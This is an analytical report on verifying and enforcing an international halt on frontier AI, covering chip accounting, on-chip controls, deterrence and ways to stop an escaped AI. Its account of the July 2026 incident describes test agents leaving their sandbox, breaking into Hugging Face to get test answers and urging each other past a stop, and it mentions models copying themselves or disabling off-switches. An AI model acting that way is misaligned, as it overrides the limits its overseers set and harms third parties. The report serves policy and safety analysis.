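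Counting chips cannot rule out a secret run at the treaty's limit, and it would be misleading for a government to promise otherwise. A ban on runs of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to verify, because the missing chips would have to be in one place or exchange a great deal of data. Eight thousand chips in one military base are more dangerous than 300,000 scattered among hundreds of businesses. If runs of 10^24 FLOP are still harmless when the treaty begins, inspectors can  safely miss some of them, but this margin shrinks as better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs.

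### Establishing what the chips are doing

At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are and have to rule out banned training. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that with inspectors on site, interviews with staff and access to company data, hiding an unapproved run would be like trying to take off from an airport without the control tower noticing. The comparison fits large, declared sites, but not a secret cluster, where there would be no inspectors to notice a run.

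A simple way to prevent large training runs is to replace the cables between chips with slower ones. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so a company with slow connections could still run models for its customers but not train anything large. This method becomes less reliable as developers learn to train with less communication between chips. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

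Software can also look for the patterns of electricity use, memory use and network traffic that are typical of training. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Suppose the software is wrong 5 percent of the time about every kind of job, and one job in a thousand is a banned run. Among 100,000 jobs, it would catch 95 of the 100 banned runs but also raise about 5,000 false alarms. Inspectors would have to investigate more than 50 alarms for each real violation they found. Nobody has systematically tested such software against people who disguise their work.

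A stronger method would check the training itself. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the training on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. Inspectors who repeat 30 intervals, about 3 percent of the original computation, have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false interval (1 − 0.9^30). Cryptographers have not yet proved any version of this method secure. An honest record of one run also does not rule out other runs, so inspectors would still have to account for how every chip was used over time.

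### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Verification would be easier if chips kept a trustworthy record of their own work. An H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's internal software. They might be good enough to check a cooperative company, but not a rival government.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors every instruction and all the data going in and out. This guarantee processor could count FLOP, record which data a developer used, or stop the chip when a licence expired. Several governments might have to renew the licence together, so that no single government could switch off another's data centres. If anyone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys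 and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

An alternative design would place thousands of small off-switches across the chip itself. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. But Ansari doubts that such small circuits could also be protected against attackers who work out the keys by measuring the circuits' electricity use.

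FlexHEG's designers are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", though they expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published a working prototype or measured how much passing all its data through a second processor would slow the chip. Ansari uses an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take about four more years to become widespread. If work began in earnest in January 2027, the chips would come into general use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari thinks that between about 2032 and 2036 chip-making could spread beyond the few companies that do it now, after which it would be much harder to make every manufacturer include the controls.

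Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could add controls to existing chips within one or two years of a design being ready, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. But in late 2025 they wrote that they knew of no significant progress in the year since that estimate of development time appeared.

Four years may be too pessimistic an estimate of how long new chips will take to spread. Epoch AI finds that AI compute sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips from the latest two years would make up about 84 percent of compute ever sold (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^2). But a secret project could still use the older chips that make up the other 16 percent, and it would need only a tiny fraction of them.

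No chip can resist every attacker who has it in a laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. Cheating only needs to cost companies and criminals more than complying, while tampering by governments should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. A well-equipped state could open and alter chips one at a time, but Ansari considers this impractical for thousands of them. That is reassuring for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs 8,000 chips, but a run of 10^24 needs only 80, which a national laboratory could plausibly alter. A secret weakness added at the factory is the more serious danger because it would affect every chip.

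### Detecting banned research

Research leaves even less to inspect. An algorithm takes up no space and gives off no heat. Eight H100 chips were enough to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Of the 28 measures Scher lists, eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching declared companies and researchers, and five for checking what declared chips are doing. The other three would keep dangerous models, methods and data from being created or spreading.

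Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. Governments could set up anonymous channels, offer asylum to informers and their families, and pay them. A US programme for reporting financial crime gives informers 10 to 30 percent of the money the authorities collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each member of a project independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 98 percent for a team of 200 but only 18 percent for a team of 10.

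Declared companies could let an AI read all their code and experiment records. It would report only possible violations, such as a new training method, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. But inspectors would have to make sure that each company had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the AI. The AI might also have its own reasons to let violations through.

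Inspectors could also read the code for every large training run and look for methods that were not public before the treaty. Someone could still discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but they couldn't use it in a big data centre. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would have to test its discoveries on monitored chips, where inspectors could spot them, or make do with its own small cluster.

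If a new model is much better than its declared training can explain, somebody has probably found a better method. Inspectors could test models for such gains without knowing anything about the research. The test is useless if a project never shows its model to anyone. Since tests and forecasts of ability are both unreliable, Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

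Most of these measures depend on people talking, applying for jobs and keeping notes. If AI systems do the research instead, a project may need only chips, a good enough model and a handful of staff, leaving 10 possible informers instead of 200. Inspectors could check whether monitored chips were running such a model, but a small hidden cluster could run it too. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban on research. That doubt seems justified, because even if most researchers obeyed the ban, a government could not be confident that its main rival had stopped.

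### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. It monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Much of its method applies to AI. A registry of chips would resemble its accounts of uranium and plutonium, and limits on chip-making machines would resemble limits on enrichment equipment. Seals are a good precedent for Ansari's standard, because a seal works as long as nobody can break it without leaving a trace.

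Inspectors should also arrive with little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises a draft of the American bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to move things before the inspectors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the replica servers make it more pressing. The chemical weapons treaty goes much further and allows inspections of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal. No country has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well they would work in a serious dispute.

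Other parts of the comparison with nuclear material fail. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors at a border can pick it up, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces. A chip emits nothing distinctive when it is switched off, and millions of identical chips do harmless work. Inspectors can remove plutonium from a country that breaks the rules, but a trained model can already be on a drive elsewhere when they arrive.

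Chips do have two advantages over nuclear material for inspectors. A future chip might report on its own use, which uranium can't do. Chips also typically last only a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, so smugglers' existing hidden stock will gradually lose its value if nobody can replenish it.

The largest difference from nuclear inspection is how much inspectors can safely miss. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that number hardly changes because it depends on physics. The equivalent number of chips would fall as researchers found ways to train models with less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold each year, inspectors who could safely miss fewer than 8,000 chips today would have to detect about 300 three years later.

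## Whether governments would adopt the limits and keep them

Even perfect inspections would achieve little if governments refused to sign an agreement or left it after a few years. The 1987 missile treaty, which put American and Soviet inspectors at each other's factory gates, lasted three decades, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. A fair amount of evidence exists about whether governments would accept limits on AI, but most of it concerns the United States.

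### What experts expected in early 2025

For the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to assess 11 categories of measure that might lead AI developers to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, usually without names, and then answer again. This lets the experts learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person.

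The panel was not optimistic about most of the measures, and it grew more doubtful of their feasibility over three rounds in January and February 2025. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. MIRI's draft treaty would need all three of the lowest-rated measures, as well as foreign inspectors. The panel also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

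Romanosky and colleagues therefore recommend steps that do not depend on the US federal government, such as legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits when they look for dangerous flaws in AI systems.

The growing pessimism is hard to interpret. The experts may have heard good arguments from one another, or they may have drifted towards the group's view. They may also have been reacting to the news that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety the same day. The panel had only 24 people, so one person changing their mind moves the result by about four percentage points. The panel was also judging whether measures were desirable as well as feasible, so experts may have given some strict rules low ratings because they thought the rules unwise, not because they expected governments to refuse them.

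The answers also predate the events of 2026, including the escapes of OpenAI's agents and calls by heads of AI companies to slow development.

### What Americans want, and what their government has done

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 points. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, the margin for Republicans would be about 2.9 × √3 ≈ 5 points, so it is likely but not certain that a majority of Republicans held this view.

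About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This is awkward for Trump, whose main argument against slowing down is that China would gain.

The poll suggests that a politician who proposed limits would find a receptive public, but it is much weaker evidence that voters would punish one who didn't. Hardly anybody wants AI to be outside human control, and the question didn't mention any drawbacks. A binding limit would have some, and most respondents also thought it highly important for the economy to grow. They also had no obvious party to vote for, since 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39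 percent trusted neither.

Trump has so far resisted the pressure. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he promised never to "stifle" the technology and announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). That week he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The planned hotline with China would not impose any limits on AI.

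Congress might act without Trump, but in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes it as divided and inactive. Garekar thinks neither major legislation nor global cooperation is likely before a major incident. A disaster might change minds quickly, but the attack on Hugging Face would have sounded like a major incident a few years ago, and Washington responded with a voluntary accord.

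### What other governments have signed

Other governments have called for more. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. This proposal comes closer to a binding limit than anything else in that autumn's diplomacy, but it would oblige states to meet when AI crossed a threshold, not to stop developing it. China is not among the countries listed, and the United States abstained, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026).

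The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, included companies as well. Its text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets no limit on how capable a model may become. Developers commit to building ways to shut down the models they control, even during training, and to disclosing known risks. They also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which inspectors would need if they had to look for secret projects.

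Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Six countries signed on the first day, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, as allAfrica (2026) reports. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. If European governments imposed that condition, Google and Meta would have a strong reason to sign, but the United States and China could still build what they liked at home.

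On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include independent oversight and cover testing, transparency and shared safeguards. Guterres said the aim was not to stop innovation. However, he formally asked states only to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

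Interest among governments has grown. At the UN's annual gathering in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a signature is better evidence of willingness when it requires the signer to give something up. Norway and Kenya have no leading AI developer to restrain. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose a lot from a strict limit, but the Paris Call requires little of them that they had not already promised.

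Governments and companies therefore agreed in 2026 to measures that look much like the voluntary standards and increased disclosure the RAND panel thought most promising. The panel's forecast has another three to eight years to run and could still turn out wrong. But so far, public concern and a series of alarming incidents have not persuaded either of the two governments whose support a halt would most need.

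Governments would also have to keep the limits after adopting them. A twenty-year halt would span five American presidential elections. If each election left an 80 percent chance that the next administration kept the agreement, the chance of it surviving all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. This estimate may be too low, because treaties create habits and officials with a stake in them, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But company pledges on AI have not lasted nearly as long, and neither did the executive order on AI that Trump revoked.

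### Dangerous technologies that governments gave up

States have given up powerful technologies many times, though people who think a halt is hopeless often assume they never do. States have begun or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Taiwan and South Korea dropped their programmes under pressure from the United States, which also protected them.

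Governments have sometimes shown restraint without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all looked into radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An attempt to ban them by treaty failed, but all three abandoned them anyway. They gave up little, since nuclear weapons were far more destructive.

Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. The United States ended its programme to develop them in 1969, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning them, along with the Soviet Union and many other countries. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious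 but could not prove much until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted the violation only in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets and defence research without reliably catching cheats. American AI companies could make the same argument against inspections of AI.

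The bans that held differ from the one that failed partly in how easily inspectors could detect violations. Making nuclear material takes large, distinctive plants that inspectors can find and monitor, while a laboratory for growing anthrax looks much like one for making vaccines. AI falls between the two because large data centres are easy to spot but small research projects are not. These precedents suggest that a ban on the largest training runs would be more likely to hold than a ban on research.

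The second difference is what a government thinks it is giving up. Governments renounce a weapon more easily when it seems redundant or when a powerful ally's protection makes it unnecessary. Neither condition applies to the United States or China, and both expect AI to bring wealth as well as military strength. Many abandoned technologies also needed years of spending before they could earn anything, and often depended on a single agency that could cancel them. AI companies sell a useful product at nearly every stage of development, and if one stops, several others continue.

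A state that secretly made anthrax could expect to keep control of it, apart from accidents, but if the people who fear AI are right, a state that secretly built a misaligned superintelligence would be among its victims. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to obey a ban even when nobody was watching. Trump evidently doesn't believe it, since he expects the winner of the race to benefit. Evidence that persuaded governments of the danger could therefore do more for a treaty than better inspection equipment.

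The historical record of technological restraint is biased in both directions. Weapons that states built are well known, while a project cancelled at the design stage may appear only in a footnote, so restraint is probably more common than it seems. But some apparent examples of restraint may just be technologies that didn't work well. Poor batteries, for instance, are a simpler explanation than fashion for the early decline of the electric car. Many examples also involve only one or two countries, and a delay in one country may not delay the world.

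### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If the United States or China broke an agreement, no court or police force could make it comply. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that rivals could restrain each other through deterrence, without any agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and model it on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state raced to build superintelligence, the others would sabotage its project. Rivals might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if necessary, destroy data centres.

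The argument holds even if leaders do not fear misaligned AI. If a rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Other states have a reason to interfere in either case, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, open data centres to some outside scrutiny, and build them far from cities.

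Some arithmetic shows how reliable the threat must be. Let G be what a state would gain from a successful dash, C what it would lose if rivals sabotaged the project, and p the chance that they would do so in time. Compared with not trying, the dash is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × C,

which is negative only if p is greater than G ÷ (G + C). If success is worth 100 and sabotage costs 20, p must be above 83 percent. To sabotage the project, rivals have to notice it in time, decide to attack, and succeed. Even if each of these steps had a 90 percent chance, p would be only 73 percent, and the dash would still look worthwhile.

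In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that states could restrain each other by threatening to attack AI projects. He argues that rivals would struggle to tell when to attack, because AI improves gradually and crosses no obvious threshold. Their intelligence about each other's laboratories would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He also thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. And a state might be able to prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence in time, so the threat could encourage it to hurry.

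The point about hundreds of targets is convincing for missiles but less so for covert sabotage, which might need to reach only the few sites that train the largest models. The obvious precedent is Stuxnet, which ruined perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. Such sabotage can delay a rival, but it is less useful as a threat, because a state that reveals how it would get into a rival's data centre gives the rival a chance to keep it out.

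A government could make the threat more frightening by risking a wider war. If the other side would lose 400 from sabotage instead of 20, p would need to be only 20 percent. But the attacker would be in that war too, so its leaders would be less likely to order the sabotage, and their rivals would know that.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and each could wait for an unmistakable attack before retaliating. MAIM would require leaders to strike first on ambiguous evidence. He and two colleagues call the result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's laboratories anxiously and a mistake could start a war.

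This seems right, and it also counts against the use of force that MIRI's draft treaty allows as a last resort. But threats are more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one, because a treaty would make mistakes less likely. Inspectors could report what was happening inside a data centre, and a fixed limit on training would give both sides the clear threshold that MAIM lacks.

### Building resilience instead

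Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would be more open with China about its intentions, gather better intelligence, and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into hardening and into practicing how to run essential services when computers fail.

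Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*. They propose strengthening the AI industry against attack and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States can get through the arrival of AGI however AGI develops. They state that the strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI or to win the race.

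Resilience is much easier to adopt than a treaty. A government can start alone, and it benefits even if its rivals do nothing. Resilience also requires less trust, though Mazarr accepts that the United States and China would not put much trust in promises alone. Nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that American voters or companies would oppose better protection for hospitals and power stations, except because of the cost.

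The plan depends heavily on AI improving gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country gains an overwhelming advantage at once. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate harms, such as an engineered disease or an AI that causes damage on its own. The uneven abilities of today's models support his view. But if AI takes over AI research, many small steps could happen within months, while rebuilding a power grid takes years. Resilience would also help less against a superintelligence outside anyone's control than against a hostile state, which has its own cities and leaders to protect.

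Protecting an AI industry from attack can also make a later treaty harder to verify. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the industry so that no enemy could destroy it in a first strike. This would make a country safer from sabotage, but foreign inspectors would find it much harder to count its chips. A government that might later want a verified halt would do better to strengthen its data centres without hiding them.

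## Whether an AI that has escaped could be stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested in an isolated environment got out and into another company's systems. The incident is good evidence about how long an escape can go unnoticed, but weaker evidence about whether people could stop a much more capable AI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and that an internal team saw some of this activity within days. In early July the agents caused an outage, but those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They closed the gaps they had found and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. A security alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents on 19 July, 54 days after the first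 unauthorised connection and eight days after the break-in.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an AI system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the attack to one of its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

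Stopping the agents was much quicker than finding them. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the day of the alert. It also quarantined the weights of the unreleased model behind most of the activity and delayed training of its frontier models, while its public products kept running.

A superintelligence would probably be much harder to stop. These agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI's account does not describe any attempt to copy their own weights to other computers. They were also clumsy. They got in each other's way, overloaded a server until it failed, and wrote out their reasoning, which investigators could read afterwards. Many already had the answers they needed but carried on for days on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check their method. An AI trying to stay free would have good reason to avoid attention and copy itself early. A leading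 company overlooked these clumsy agents on its own machines for weeks, so it would be unwise to count on noticing a more careful one.

### Switching off servers and recalling copies

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on computers it controls. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026, when it suspended two of its models for everyone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company could not check its customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted the restriction.

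Even in this easy case, the AI would have to be shut down in more than one place. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. But the developer knows which ones, and can stop sending work to them or ask their owners to cut the power.

Once a thief or the model itself has copied the weights elsewhere, the developer has no command that reaches the copy. Copying can be fast. A terabyte, roughly the size of the best open models, is 8 × 10^12 bits, so a connection that carries a billion bits a second needs

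8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

In the eight days between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert, such a connection could have carried about 86 copies. A copy on an unplugged drive uses no electricity and sends no signals, so nobody can find it by watching networks or power lines.

A running copy is easier to find than a stored one. A terabyte of weights would fill the memory of about 13 H100s, so the AI would need a small cluster rather than a laptop. Cloud companies could look for unexplained work on clusters of that size. Running copies would be harder to find if developers learned to fit the same ability into smaller models.

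If an escaped AI keeps copying itself, stopping it depends heavily on how quickly defenders can shut the copies down. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, and each day their number doubles before defenders shut down a fixed share of them. If defenders shut down 60 percent, the number falls by a fifth each day and reaches one after about a month. If they shut down only 40 percent, it grows by a fifth each day and reaches about 285,000 in the same time, unless the AI runs out of chips first. Even in the first case, someone could restart the AI from a stored copy.

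Developers also cannot assume that a model will leave its off-switch alone. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that people have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. This is a reason to put the switch where the model has no access to it, such as in the data centre's power supply, rather than to do without one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

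The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals mainly with the easier case. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It would also require companies to report incidents and preserve records of them. In the announcement, Lieu complains that the government had to use an export law against Anthropic's models because it had no direct power to shut them down.

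The bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The maximum daily fine would normally be $2 million, rising to $20 million if a company disobeyed an emergency order. At the higher maximum, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from a system that earned exactly $500 million.

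The bill would probably not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The agents escaped during a test, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. This is a serious gap, because a laboratory's strongest models are often unreleased, and a test is a likely place for a new model to do something unexpected. Congress could close this gap by covering internal systems and any test whose effects spread beyond the developer's own computers.

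Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is also slow. OpenAI's agents set off the alert eight days after breaking into Hugging Face.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. If that fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It should then have a better chance in the House, because Democrats will have the majority and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down.

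The law would be useful even with these gaps. Without it, a company could discover during an emergency that it had never worked out how to stop everything at once. But no fine can make a company switch off copies it does not control. Governments would need other methods to stop an AI that has already spread around the world.

### Electromagnetic pulses

Writing for RAND in November 2025, Vermeer assessed three last resorts against a rogue AI. He assumed that the AI had spread or was about to spread across the world and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose methods that might work globally and that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone.

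The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead explodes far above the ground, and its radiation ionises the air below and produces a very brief, intense electric field. The field creates high voltages in wires and circuits, which can disrupt or destroy electronics. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre piece of metal and more across longer cables.

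In the Starfish Prime test of 1962, the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton warhead 250 miles above the Pacific, according to Vox. The electromagnetic pulse put out street lights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, around 900 miles away, though most equipment on the islands kept working.

Starfish Prime also illustrates a trade-off between reach and strength. A higher explosion affects a larger area, but more weakly. To get the strongest fields on the ground, the warhead must generally explode below 100 kilometres, a quarter of the height of the 1962 test. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

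15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with pauses between them of unknown length while the atmosphere recovered.

Even then the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, which would reduce the 500 volts to 50. Large data centres are often built in a similar way. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do to real data centres without setting one off.

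The power grid would be more vulnerable, because its cables are very long. Losing power might stop the AI, but it would also stop hospitals, water pumps and the computers people would need to fight back. An AI with backups or shielded robots could recover first. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option, and that it is extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions it would need to work. If people know where the AI is running, they don't need a pulse, because they can cut the power to those buildings. Otherwise, they have to attack a large part of the planet, including all the places there where the AI isn't running.

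### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. The internet has no central switch, because its designers wanted it to keep working when parts of it failed. Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt the internet.

| Method | What it would require | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
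| Shut down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its main servers | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

The second method may be the most practical, since nine of the 12 organisations are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep their own copy of the directory, so most websites would remain reachable for about a day. And the directory exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers, so losing it would hardly hinder an AI.

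Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder for the AI to avoid, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect them all in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but the remaining connections could still be enough for an AI.

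A partial shutdown that slowed the internet down would do much more to prevent an escaped AI from making new copies of itself than to stop existing copies from working together. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours at a billion bits a second. Over a satellite link that carried a million bits a second, it would take about three months, and over a link a hundred times faster than that, 22 hours. A short instruction to an existing copy would arrive almost at once over either link. Slowing the internet down would therefore be more useful in the first hours of an escape than later.

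Shutting down the internet would cause severe damage, because banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces depend on it. The people trying to remove the AI would also have to coordinate without the internet. A shutdown would not delete any copies of the AI, so somebody would have to find and delete every one before reconnecting. Vermeer judges the first two methods technically challenging but perhaps feasible for a time, and the third probably infeasible without rebuilding parts of the internet to make disconnection easier.

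### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread between computers and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue. The other, hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue and delete them.

Both would have to break into computers around the world, including many owned by innocent people. Vermeer thinks this would probably be possible by then, since the rogue AI would be able to do it too. It would be harder to make the hunter capable enough to win while keeping it under control. Restricting what it may do could leave it weaker than an unrestricted rogue, but without restrictions it might become a second rogue AI. If the hunter had an off-switch, the rogue might find it and use it.

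The hunter's makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions. He rates AI tools as more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative.

OpenAI found that its agents in the July incident did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent paused because it recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A hunter with the same weakness might change sides after reading a message from the AI it was supposed to delete.

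People could combine the three options. Vermeer suggests that they might first send AI tools to hunt the rogue AI, then restrict the internet to stop it from spreading again, and use an electromagnetic pulse only if everything else failed. The order matters because the hunting tools need networks to travel through, and a pulse could destroy the data centres they run on.

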